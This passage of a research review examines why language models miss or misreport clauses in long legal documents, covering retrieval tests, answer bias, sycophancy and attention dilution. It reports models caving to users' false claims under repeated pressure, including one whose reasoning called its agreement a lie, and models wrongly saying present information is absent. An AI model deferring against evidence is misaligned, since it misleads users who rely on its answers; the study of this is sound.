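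Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) raises another objection, that 72.4% of the pairs require outside knowledge, so a model could score low because it struggles with that knowledge as well as with the wording. Chroma's own test avoids this problem. Its staff wrote eight needles that answer a question about writing advice, some worded more like the question than others, and did the same for a question about search software. They tested 18 models at eight text lengths. On short texts, the better models handled every wording. As the texts grew, scores fell faster for the needles that were less like the question. Chroma benefits from this result because it sells software that finds relevant passages so a model doesn't have to read the whole text. But it published its code, and its result agrees with that of Modarressi and colleagues.

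### Short passages and where they sit

A short passage is easier to miss than a long one. In 2025, researchers tested this in more than 150,000 runs across eleven models, placing a small, medium or large passage containing the answer among documents that did not help. On biomedical questions, GPT-4o answered 77% correctly with small passages and 98% with large ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 48% to 73%. The researchers suspect that a longer passage attracts more attention because it contains more relevant words. In their main experiment, the larger passages also made up a larger share of the text, which may account for part of the gap.

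A contract may have two pages on termination and half a sentence on an exception to it. If the biomedical result carries over to contracts, the model is more likely to miss the exception than the main terms. A user who asks whether a restriction applies would then learn about the restriction but not the exception that lifts it.

The position of the relevant passage matters too, but researchers disagree about how. Since 2023 many have reported an effect called "lost in the middle", in which models use the start and end of a text better than its middle. Others looked for it and did not find it. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suggest that the two groups filled different shares of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. They tested six open-weight models with windows from 8K to 128K tokens, putting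 the relevant passage at the start, middle or end of the text. Some of their questions were close to existence questions, such as whether the text says that John's kitchen has a marble floor.

When the text filled up to half of the context window, the models were least accurate on content in the middle. With longer texts, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. This could explain why the studies disagree, since the early ones used texts of up to about 6,000 tokens and one that found no effect used about 100,000.

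By this rule, which pages of a contract are risky depends on the model, because a contract of 60,000 tokens fills almost half of a 128K window but only 6% of a million-token window. Other results don't fit the rule, though. In the study of passage size, Gemini 2.0 Flash found small passages 94% of the time at the start of the text but only 33% near the end. Chroma tried eleven positions and saw no notable difference. Modarressi and colleagues saw a dip in the middle at 32K for one-step questions, but on two-step questions long texts lowered scores at every position. Position clearly matters in some tests, but the evidence is too inconsistent for a lawyer to use it to decide which pages to reread.

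### Near-matches

Near-matches can produce a false "no" as well as a false "yes". One of Chroma's questions is "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The text contained the answer, and Chroma added up to four sentences that almost answered the question, such as one about a professor's advice and one about the classmate's worst advice. Adding one such sentence lowered scores, adding four lowered them further, and the drop was larger in longer texts.

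The models failed differently depending on their developer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that there was no answer, while the GPT models more often gave confident but wrong answers. The text contained the answer each time, so the Claude models had missed something that was there. A cautious model could make the same mistake with an agreement that contains both a non-solicitation clause and a non-compete.

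A near-match lowers scores most when it shares more words with the question than the real answer does. Modarressi and colleagues added a sentence that contained the question's key word, such as "Dresden", but had nothing to do with the answer. This reduced the longest text on which GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its base score from 8K to 1K. *UNREAL* (2026) uses the same test and reports that passages resembling the question lower scores more than the same number of random ones, and that the gap widens as more text is added.

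Models also lose accuracy on long texts that contain no deliberately planted traps. Chroma asked 306 questions about chat histories averaging 113,000 tokens, then asked them again with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every family of models did better on the extracts, including models that reasoned before answering. The 18 models also found needles more easily when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order, though Chroma does not know why. If the effect holds for contracts, their orderly structure makes a single clause harder to find.

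### Failing to find and failing to report

In one of the chat histories, a user mentions attending a gardening workshop and later planting tomato saplings. Chroma asked Claude Sonnet 4 how many days had passed between the two. The model replied that the dates "are not provided in the chat history", but they were. It may have missed the dates, or it may have found them and judged them too uncertain to use. The reply doesn't show which happened, and better search would help only if the model had missed them.

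In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these cases apart by looking inside three small models. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the text into a new set of numbers. The researchers gave the models lists of 100 pairs of random codes and asked for the code paired with a given one. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers at one layer, to predict where in the list the right pair was. For every position in the list, the probe at some layer was almost always right, even when the model gave a wrong code or said the list did not contain the one asked for. The probes also beat the models' own answers on questions about 30 documents, but by a smaller margin.

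The models took more layers to locate items in the middle of the input, as measured by when probes of those layers reached peak accuracy. The later a probe peaked, the less often the model answered correctly, which suggests that a model can locate a passage too late in its processing to make good use of it.

The experiment shows that information about the location exists inside the model, but not that the model could have used it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that encoding an item's location differs from being able to cite it. The probes also had an easier task than a model answering an existence question, because every list contained the target. The probe had to choose among 100 positions but never had to decide whether the item was there.

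A developer's training choices can also make a model fail to report content that is there. Arize's *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, a blog post from a company that sells AI monitoring tools, describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 2.1 retrieved only 27% of needles. Anthropic had trained the model not to answer from a document that lacked enough information. Anthropic responded to the result by repeating the test with a needle closer to the topic of the surrounding text. The training may have led the model to treat a sentence unrelated to its surroundings as poor evidence. The refusals that Eliav recorded on very long texts could have a similar cause.

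### What has improved by 2026

The clearest gains are on a test called MRCR. The tester fills a long conversation with similar requests, such as several for a poem on the same subject, and asks the model to reproduce the reply to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives March scores for the version with eight similar requests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts between 512K and a million tokens. The programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256K and 512K tokens and 96.3% between 512K and a million. The best models can now find the right item among several similar ones in a text far longer than most contracts.

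MRCR doesn't test whether models can find content worded differently from the question, because its questions describe the request in much the same terms as the text does. Running NoLiMa on the new models would show whether they still depend on shared words, but recent work has mostly used it on smaller models. *HeadMem* (November 2026) runs it on Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the original twelve on short texts. GPT-6 Astra may well do far better than GPT-4o did, but we can't work out how much better from its MRCR score.

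The effect of position has shrunk in some tests. One small developer's *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) reports needle recall only 4–6% lower in the middle of texts longer than 100K. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, used a harder task. Models had to solve a school maths problem placed in the middle or at the end of a text full of other problems, with 50 problems tested per condition. When the other problems came with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash scored 88 percentage points lower at 64K if the problem was in the middle rather than at the end. Its successor scored 32 points lower, and three other new models lost at most 4 points.

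When the other problems had no solutions, all four new models did worse on a problem in the middle of the text, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and length. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8K text brought their scores back to within 4 points of normal, so the models could do the maths. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. At least those older models seem to have confused similar problems more than they overlooked the middle of the text.

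Models still leave things out when an answer draws on many places in a file. *MLCR-AA*, a test from the company Wisedocs, measures how well models synthesize long medical records in the way insurance reviewers need. On Artificial Analysis' results page for the test, the best completeness score is 64.8%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the best pass rate is 43.9%, by Claude Fable 5.2. If completeness is the share of required points that an answer covers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out about a third of them. A reader who assumes a summary is complete will conclude that the file doesn't mention the missing points, even though the model didn't say that.

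Longer inputs make such tasks harder, at least for models from 2025. *CorpusQA* (2026) asks questions that require analysing a whole collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 on collections of 128K tokens and 50.7 on collections of a million tokens, the highest score among the three models tested at that length.

### One clause, three questions

Suppose the distribution agreement says, "The Distributor shall not, during the Term, sell similar goods made by others." The forty-page agreement might be 25,000 tokens long, so the 32K results for Llama 3.3 70B are a reasonable guide. The table pairs each of three ways of asking about the clause with the most similar kind of NoLiMa question.

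| Question | What the model has to connect | Nearest score at 32K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Does it say the Distributor shall not sell similar goods?" | Nothing, since the words match | 98.5% |
| "Does it stop the dealer from stocking rival brands?" | "Rival brands" with "similar goods made by others" | 56.2% |
| "Does it contain a term that could breach competition law?" | The clause with non-competes, and non-competes with competition law | 25.9% |

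The score for the paraphrase is probably too low, because "dealer" and "distributor" are close in meaning, while a model has to know that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden to connect those two. Chroma's results suggest that the paraphrase will still do worse than the contract's own words, and that the difference will grow as the file gets longer.

The question about legal effect has further problems. A section of the agreement headed "Compliance with Competition Law" that only tells both parties to obey the law would share more words with the question than the clause does, much like the added sentence about Dresden. The clause is also a single line. A model that missed it might still answer "yes" because of another term, such as one that fixes resale prices, and the lawyer would not learn that the model had missed the clause.

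A leading model of late 2026 should find the clause almost every time when the question uses the contract's own words. It will probably also do better than Llama on the other two questions, though by an unknown amount, so a "no" to the question about competition law is less reliable than a "no" to the first question. But a lawyer who has not yet found the clause does not know its wording, and has to ask about its subject or effect.

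## Answer bias and sycophancy as causes of a false yes

A lawyer asks whether a distribution agreement contains a non-compete, and the model says yes although the agreement has none. The model may have misread the agreement or mistaken a similar clause for a non-compete. The error may also come from how it responds to the question. It may have an answer bias towards "yes", or it may accept a presupposition, such as the one in "How long does the non-compete last?" It may also be sycophantic, deferring to a lawyer who seems to expect a non-compete.

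The lawyer can counter a lean towards "yes" by having the model choose between two statements, and can counter deference by not saying which answer they expect. Neither step helps with a presupposition, which the lawyer has to notice before they can remove it.

### Four versions of one question

A tester can separate the causes by asking the model four questions about a set of agreements, some with a non-compete clause and some without. The table shows which error each cause would add.

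| Question | Lean towards "yes" | Accepting a presupposition | Deferring to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Does the agreement contain a non-compete?" | false confirmation | no effect | no effect |
| "Is a non-compete absent from the agreement?" | missed mention | no effect | no effect |
| "I doubt there is a non-compete, but the form asks how long it lasts. What do I enter?" | no effect | false confirmation | missed mention |
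| "I think there is a non-compete. Which is right: (A) there is one, or (B) there is none?" | no effect | no effect | false confirmation |

If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether the clause is there and when asked whether it is absent, its answers contradict each other. The tester can see this without knowing whether the agreement contains the clause.

Someone who asks whether a clause is absent may sound as if they expect it to be, in which case deference would also produce a "yes". The A/B version avoids this problem because it states the user's expectation outright and has no "yes" option. It needs a second version in which the user thinks there is no non-compete, and half the copies should list the two statements in the opposite order.

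The question about the form helps separate presupposition from deference. "How long does the non-compete last?" presupposes that there is a non-compete, and asking it normally suggests that the user believes there is one. Here the user doubts it, so a model that replies "two years" is not deferring to the user's belief. Deference could still play a part, because the user wants something to enter on the form.

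The wording of the reversal also matters. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models to judge short inferences about what is probable. The models got 52.3% right when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid", although the correct answers were the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and to 84.5% of those with "not". People often say "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, and the models may have interpreted the questions that way. "Does the agreement not contain a non-compete?" is ambiguous in the same way, so it is safer to ask whether a non-compete is "absent".

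### Acquiescence in people and in models

In surveys, people say "yes", "true" or "agree" more often than their opinions warrant, which psychologists call acquiescence. Researchers can measure it by giving half the respondents a statement and the other half its opposite. If everyone answers from their opinions, the shares who accept each add up to 100%, and any excess is acquiescence. Hill and Roberts used opposed questions in 2023 and found that acquiescence inflates estimates of belief in conspiracy theories. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* later traced one pattern in their data to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, so some people may say "yes" without having read the question.

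Models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up the habit. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on nine tasks with legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Braun puts the human effect at around 10%, citing an earlier estimate. Each question came in five phrasings, which for a task about valid and void clauses would be:

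- "What kind of clause is this?", with "Valid" and "Void" as the options
- "Is this clause valid?"
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

In English, all five models gave the negative answer more often to the plain yes/no question than to the neutral choice, by 31% to 203%. Four of the five also answered "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" more often than they had chosen the negative option in the neutral choice, even though "no" here means that the clause is valid. Braun concluded that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

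The comparison for "Do you disagree" is mismatched because it sets the number of "no" answers, which there mean "valid", against the number of times the model chose "void". In the neutral version of the English tasks, Llama 3.1 8B chose the positive option 2,915 times and the negative one 479 times. It answered "no" to the "disagree" version 1,390 times. That is almost three times 479, but a model that stuck to its judgments would have said "no" 2,915 times. By that standard, all five models said "no" too rarely.

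Asking a question in two opposite wordings removes the need for a neutral baseline. A model with consistent judgments answers "yes" to only one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half of its answers across both wordings should be "yes". Braun's counts for the English tasks work out as follows.

| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | "Yes" overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
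| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

On this measure, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans. The figures range from 53% to 81% in Polish and from 43% to 67% in German. The awkward wording of "Do you disagree" may have confused the models, but that doesn't fully explain the results. Llama 3.3 70B said "yes" to this question 92% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, and consistency with its "agree" answers would have given 62%.

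Braun's data suggest that the five models tested are less likely to report something when asked a yes/no question in English than when choosing between two named options. All five gave more correct negatives in the yes/no form, but also more incorrect ones. This could reflect a bias against "yes", but it could also reflect a bias toward the first option, because the positive option always came first when the two options were named.

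Whether such a shift helps depends on which error the model already makes. On a task about non-compete clauses, Llama 3.3 70B made only nine false confirmations in the neutral form, a rate of 2%, so a push towards "no" mostly turns correct answers into wrong ones. On a task about confidentiality, Mistral's rate was 48%, and the same push improves accuracy.

### Which way models lean, and towards what

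Some newer models lean towards "yes" and others towards "no". Hasan and colleagues measured this lean as accuracy on items whose right answer is "yes" minus accuracy on items whose right answer is "no". Of their 29 models, 15 leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +10 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7 −25 and GPT-5.4-mini −34. Even within the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model scored +28 and the 14-billion-parameter model −39. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, and the items were only a few sentences long, so the figures may not hold for a model that reasons step by step about a long contract. They do rule out a general yes-bias as the default explanation for a false yes.

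A model that leans towards "yes" may be favouring the word itself, its place in the list of options, or agreement with what the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it, and also swapped the order of "yes" and "no". On Huang's scale, a model scores +1 if it always says "yes" to both questions and −1 if it always says "no" to both. Llama 3.3 70B would score +0.30 on Braun's "agree" and "disagree" questions.

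Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first among the options, and Huang's formulas imply a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two, −0.70, does not depend on the order of the options, and Huang attributes it to the word itself. Half the difference between the scores, −0.21, reflects a pull towards whichever option comes last.

GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, scored only −0.08, so it would pass a test that just reverses the question. But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it showed a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Perhaps a bias against the word "yes" had cancelled this out. If so, the bias towards affirming could appear in a contract-review product that makes the model choose between coded options, even though a yes/no test had missed it.

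### Dividing out the lean

A tester with access to a model's answer probabilities can try to remove its answer bias. The usual starting point is the model's label prior, the probability it gives each answer word before the content of the question has any influence. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) describes a method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021. The tester replaces the question in the prompt with an empty placeholder, such as "N/A", and records the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For each real question, the tester then divides the probability of each answer by the one recorded for that answer with the placeholder.

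Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 40% and "no" 60% when the question is "N/A". For a real question, it gives "yes" 45% and "no" 55%, so it would answer "no". Dividing each probability for the real question by the matching one for "N/A" gives 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.125 for "yes" and 0.55 / 0.60 = 0.917 for "no". Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives 55% for "yes" and 45% for "no", so the answer changes to "yes".

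Using a blank input to measure and correct a model's answer bias can go wrong with documents. Suppose a tester asks whether an agreement contains a non-compete but replaces the agreement with "N/A". The correct answer is "no", because an empty document contains no non-compete. The method would treat that answer as bias and push later answers towards "yes", adding false confirmations.

Another method, Batch Calibration, uses the model's average prediction over a batch of real questions as the prior. It has a similar weakness when the item is rare, as most-favoured-nation clauses are in Tekin's contracts. A model that reads the contracts well will answer "no" nearly every time, and the correction will treat this as bias and shift the model's answers toward "yes".

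Bhatt and Ivanova avoid this by calibrating on questions with known answers, half "yes" and half "no". For each answer word, they average the logarithm of its probability over these questions and subtract that average from its later scores. About 100 questions were enough. Before correction, all 12 open-weight models they tested leaned moderately towards "no" on yes/no questions. On a set of short reading-comprehension questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, gave the same answer 91% of the time and got 59% right. The correction raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points and that of the instruction-trained version, which started at 87%, by two.

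The correction rarely transfers to a different setup. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied one model's correction to another model in the same family, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. It did no better with a different prompt, and with a different set of questions it kept that much in 22% of cases. A firm that calibrates a model on leases would have to recalibrate it for distribution agreements. The correction also shifts only the model's criterion and leaves its d' unchanged, so it cannot help a model that can't tell present from absent.

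### False confirmation without the word "yes"

Image researchers were testing models on absent items by 2023. POPE, from that year, tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture, and pairs objects that are there with objects that are not. In *Multimodal Needle in a Haystack*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave models a set of images and a caption, and asked for the location of the matching picture. In half the cases no picture matched, and the right answer was "-1".

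When asked to find a picture that was absent from a set of ten ordinary images, GPT-4o correctly reported its absence 89.4% of the time. This fell to 1.3% when each of the ten images was a grid of 16 small pictures. With the grids, GPT-4o still gave a location every time the picture was present, so its answers barely depended on whether the picture was there. Claude 3 Opus was little better at telling the two cases apart, but it was less biased toward saying yes. It gave a location for 65% of the pictures that were present and 62% of those that were absent.

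These are old models and the test used pictures, but it shows that a model can constantly confirm absent things even when "yes" isn't one of the possible answers. The instructions were the same for ten pictures as for 160, so a fixed tendency to please the user or a fixed bias towards one answer can't by itself explain why the errors multiplied as pictures were added. The models must also have become worse at telling whether the picture was there.

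### Accepting a presupposition

A model may accept a question's false presupposition because it lacks the relevant knowledge, because it doesn't check, or because it goes along with the user despite having the knowledge. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tried to distinguish ignorance from sycophancy. Their test, SYCON-Bench, includes 200 general-knowledge questions with false presuppositions. When a model failed to correct a presupposition, they asked it directly whether the presupposition was true or false. Models correctly answered "false" in 51–75% of these cases, depending on the model. The researchers concluded that the models had gone along with the user despite having the knowledge to correct them.

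The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because random guessing would score about 50% on true/false questions. A score of 75% could reflect knowledge on half the questions and chance on the rest, and a score of 51% could reflect almost no knowledge. Every presupposition in the check was also false, so a bias towards the word "false" would look like knowledge.

Even a model that has the correct information may accept a false presupposition for reasons other than sycophancy. It may have answered how something works or how long it lasts without checking what the question assumed. Another result from the same study points to this explanation. Hong and colleagues tried several prompts meant to reduce sycophancy, such as an instruction to ignore the user's opinion or to answer as a person called Andrew. In debates, where the user openly disagreed with the model, models given the Andrew prompt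 held their position for up to 64% longer. The prompts had no clear effect on false presuppositions. If a tendency to agree with the user caused both failures, the same prompts should have helped with both.

### Deferring to the user

Models give way when a user keeps insisting. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is sure of something false and answers each correction with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. Each conversation opened with one of 100 general-knowledge questions of the kind Hong and colleagues used. For each commercial model, the table shows how many questions it failed by not correcting the user in its first reply, and the total after adding those where it gave way later.

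| Model | First reply | By turn 5 | By turn 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

Four of the models, including a small open-weight one, write out reasoning before they reply. When these models gave in to a false presupposition, their reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–83% of cases. For example, when a simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed at turn 12, although its reasoning had described agreeing as a lie. Such a case is much better evidence of sycophancy than the true/false check, because the model gave the right answer first and its reasoning still contained that answer when it gave in.

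The first column, where the rates are 2–8%, applies to a lawyer who asks one question and reads the reply. The later columns apply to a lawyer who writes back "Are you sure? My client told me there was one" and then keeps pressing. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 22% for plain disagreement.

The wording of a single message can also sway a model. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open-weight models and added a wrong answer in 21 framings. Accuracy fell most, by 29 percentage points to 28%, with "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" But X is a literally correct reply to that question, so part of the drop may not be deference. The next strongest framing, attributing the answer to an expert, lowered accuracy by 16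 points. Changing the user's claimed expertise or adding social pressure made a difference of at most two points. A lawyer therefore has more to gain from leaving out what they think the answer is than from leaving out that they are a lawyer.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that deference to the user is one case of revising an answer in light of new information, which models need to do. The researchers gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer attributed to various sources. An expert, a reference work or a lookup tool swayed the models more than the user did. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often. It made little difference whether the models were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader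 would, although it should have mattered if they were trying to win the user's approval.

Models that followed the user's suggestions more often also followed good evidence more often. Claude Opus 5 accepted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Prompts against sycophancy lowered both rates. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected corrections it should have accepted.

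Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, which rewards replies that people rate highly, because people tend to rate agreement highly. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Models that had learned from example conversations but had not yet had preference training already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. When the researchers challenged correct answers to maths and medical questions, models trained only to predict text abandoned between 59% and 78% of them. The largest model had eight billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in frontier models. If it holds, developers can't remove sycophancy just by changing how people rate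 replies.

### Does sycophancy explain false confirmations in long documents?

The evidence for sycophancy as a cause is that models accept users' false claims, sometimes even when their own reasoning contains the right answer. But nearly all of this evidence comes from general-knowledge questions, where the model has to weigh the user's claim against its memory, whereas a model asked about a contract can check the text. Seo and colleagues deliberately excluded questions that need a text to answer.

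If Shapira and colleagues are right that models give more weight to better-supported claims, a model should usually follow a contract in the prompt over the user's hunch. Eliav's results fit this, since the models rarely agreed with false premises. But the text in that study always stated the true value, so the model could check the user's claim against it. An agreement without a non-compete usually doesn't mention that it lacks one, so the user's "I think there is one" may be the only statement on the subject in the prompt. Deference could therefore be a bigger problem for absent items than Eliav's results suggest.

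Sycophancy is a weaker explanation for the fabrications that Roig recorded, because the probes offer no opinion and nobody argues with the model afterwards. A more natural explanation is that the model accepts the probes' presuppositions. A bias towards "yes" can't explain the fabrications, because the answer is a figure or a name.

Sycophancy also doesn't easily explain the effect of length. GLM 4.6 fabricated about ten times as often at 200,000 tokens as at 32,000, although Roig asked the same kinds of question at both lengths. Sycophancy could still play a part if a model that has lost track of a long text gives more weight to what the user implies. The model would then err because it had lost track of the text, and deference would affect which wrong answer it gave.

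Sycophancy is probably a minor cause of false confirmation when a user asks a single neutral question about a document. If the question contains a presupposition, that is probably a larger cause. Sycophancy becomes a more likely cause when the user states a belief, and more likely still when they repeat it after the model has said no.

### What an experiment would have to vary

A proper test would put the four versions of the question to generated agreements, in which the tester knows every clause. Besides the wording, it would vary:

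- what the agreement says: that there is a non-compete, that the distributor may sell competing goods, nothing on the subject, or a near-match such as a non-solicitation clause
- what the user says they expect: a non-compete, no non-compete, or nothing
- who makes the claim: the user, or a colleague's memo in the same prompt
- the length of the file, from a few thousand tokens to several hundred thousand

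Comparing an agreement that permits competing goods with one that doesn't mention them matters most for sycophancy. If the user's opinion causes more false confirmations when the agreement is silent, models are treating that opinion as evidence, which the text can outweigh. If it causes as many when the agreement plainly permits competing goods, models are agreeing with the user even though the text contradicts the user. Varying the file's length then shows whether the user's opinion has more influence in longer files.

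Scoring should not reintroduce answer bias. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words, without options to choose from, and used a second model to classify the replies. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. In a test on a contract, the second model should not see how the tester worded the question.

The test also needs about 1,100 absent items for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-confirmation rates of 20% and 25%. Testing every wording on the same agreements would reduce that number.

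Finally, a test for sycophancy has to include cases where the user is right. Suppose that when a lawyer says "I think there is a non-compete," a model's hit rate and false-confirmation rate both rise but its d' stays the same. The model has only become more likely to report the clause, and whether that is a fault depends on how often the lawyer's hunch is correct. A test in which every hunch is wrong would count the whole increase as sycophancy, and would favor a model that ignores lawyers even when they have found the clause.

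## Why absence is hard for a language model to detect

Two causes could explain why some models fabricate more when asked about longer documents. Attention always returns something, even when nothing in the text matches, and a longer text has more passages that a model could mistake for the thing asked about. Answer bias and sycophancy don't easily explain the increase.

### How attention shares out its weight

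When a model produces a word, it compares its current state with every earlier position in the text. Each position has a key, a list of numbers that describes what is there, and a value, a list of numbers that the position can pass on. The current position has a query, which describes what would be useful now. In the standard form that Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, the match score between the query q and the key k at position j is

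z_j = (q · k_j) / √L

where q · k_j multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and L is the length of the lists. The model then turns the scores into weights:

w_j = exp(z_j) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_T)]

T is the number of positions. The output is the weighted average of all the values. Each layer of a model has many units, called heads, that compute such an average.

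An attention head's weights always add up to one, because softmax divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. Suppose a text has 1,000 positions and none has anything to do with the query, so all score 0. Each gets a weight of 0.1%, and the head outputs the average of 1,000 irrelevant values rather than nothing.

The weights also don't show how good the best match was. Adding 6 to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out, so a passage that scores 8 against a background of 0 gets the same weight as one that scores 2 against a background of −6. In an agreement without a non-compete, a non-solicitation clause can therefore get most of a head's weight if its score is far enough above the others.

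Length matters because every position gets some attention weight, however poorly it matches. Each position's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, which is about 2,981 for a score of 8 and 1 for a score of 0. A position scoring 8 among 1,000 others scoring 0 gets 2,981 / 3,981, or about 75% of the weight. Among 100,000 others, it gets 2,981 / 102,981, or about 3%. It is still the best match, but about 97% of the attention head's output now comes from irrelevant text.

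Bansal and colleagues call this score dilution, and they worked out how far ahead a passage must be to escape it. To hold a share s of the weight against N other positions, it needs a lead of

ln[N × s / (1 − s)]

For a share of 75%, that is 8.0 among 1,000 positions and 12.6 among 100,000. Every tenfold increase in length adds another 2.3.

A lead of 8 is realistic when the rest of the text is clearly irrelevant. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured attention scores in Llama 3.1 8B, using the 1–2% of heads that attend most strongly to the passage with the answer. That passage scored 7 to 10 higher than repetitive filler, but only 2 to 3 higher than near-matches, which were passages on the same topic without the answer. On average, a token in a near-match received about 340 times as much attention weight as a token of filler. If near-matches make up a tenth of the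 surrounding text and filler the rest, near-matches receive about 97% of the attention weight that goes to that text.

Gao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on one set of questions with 128K-token texts, replacing more and more of the filler with near-matches. Replacing the first 10% of the filler caused 58% of the total drop in accuracy from replacing all of it.

Researchers have proposed changes to the attention formula. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes multiplying every score by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, which also increases the best match's lead. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies a formula that can give low-scoring positions no weight. Both changes help a model keep attending to a relevant passage when the text contains one. But the weights still add up to one, so when the item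 is absent, both changes could concentrate more weight on the closest match.

### AbsenceBench

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether models notice that something is missing. The researchers gave models a document and an edited copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to a software project's code). The two versions together averaged 5,000 tokens, and a short computer program could have found the missing lines in all 4,302 cases.

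The score is F1, which combines P, the share of listed lines that really are missing, with R, the share of missing lines that the model lists:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A model that copied the whole original would get perfect recall (R) but a poor F1 score. Here are some of the results, in per cent.

| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
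| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.6 | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

Mixtral had the lowest average of the 14 models, but it has a perfect score on needle tests of the same length.

Fu and colleagues then reversed the task for three models, adding lines instead of removing them. The models' F1 scores were about 99.5% on poems and between 86% and 97% on pull requests. The apparent striking gap between noticing presence and noticing absence comes from a comparison that isn't quite fair. The added lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and the prompts mentioned Harry Potter, so a model could pick them out by topic without comparing the two versions. Adding lines from other poems by the same poet would have been a closer counterpart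 to removing lines.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a high omission rate removes several lines in a row, so a model can copy out the whole run once it has found the start. Part of the effect probably comes from how F1 is calculated. If a 500-line poem is missing half its lines, a model that lists 80% of the missing lines and 2% of the remaining ones gets an F1 of 88%. If only ten lines are missing, the same rates give an F1 of 58%, because the model lists more lines wrongly than correctly.

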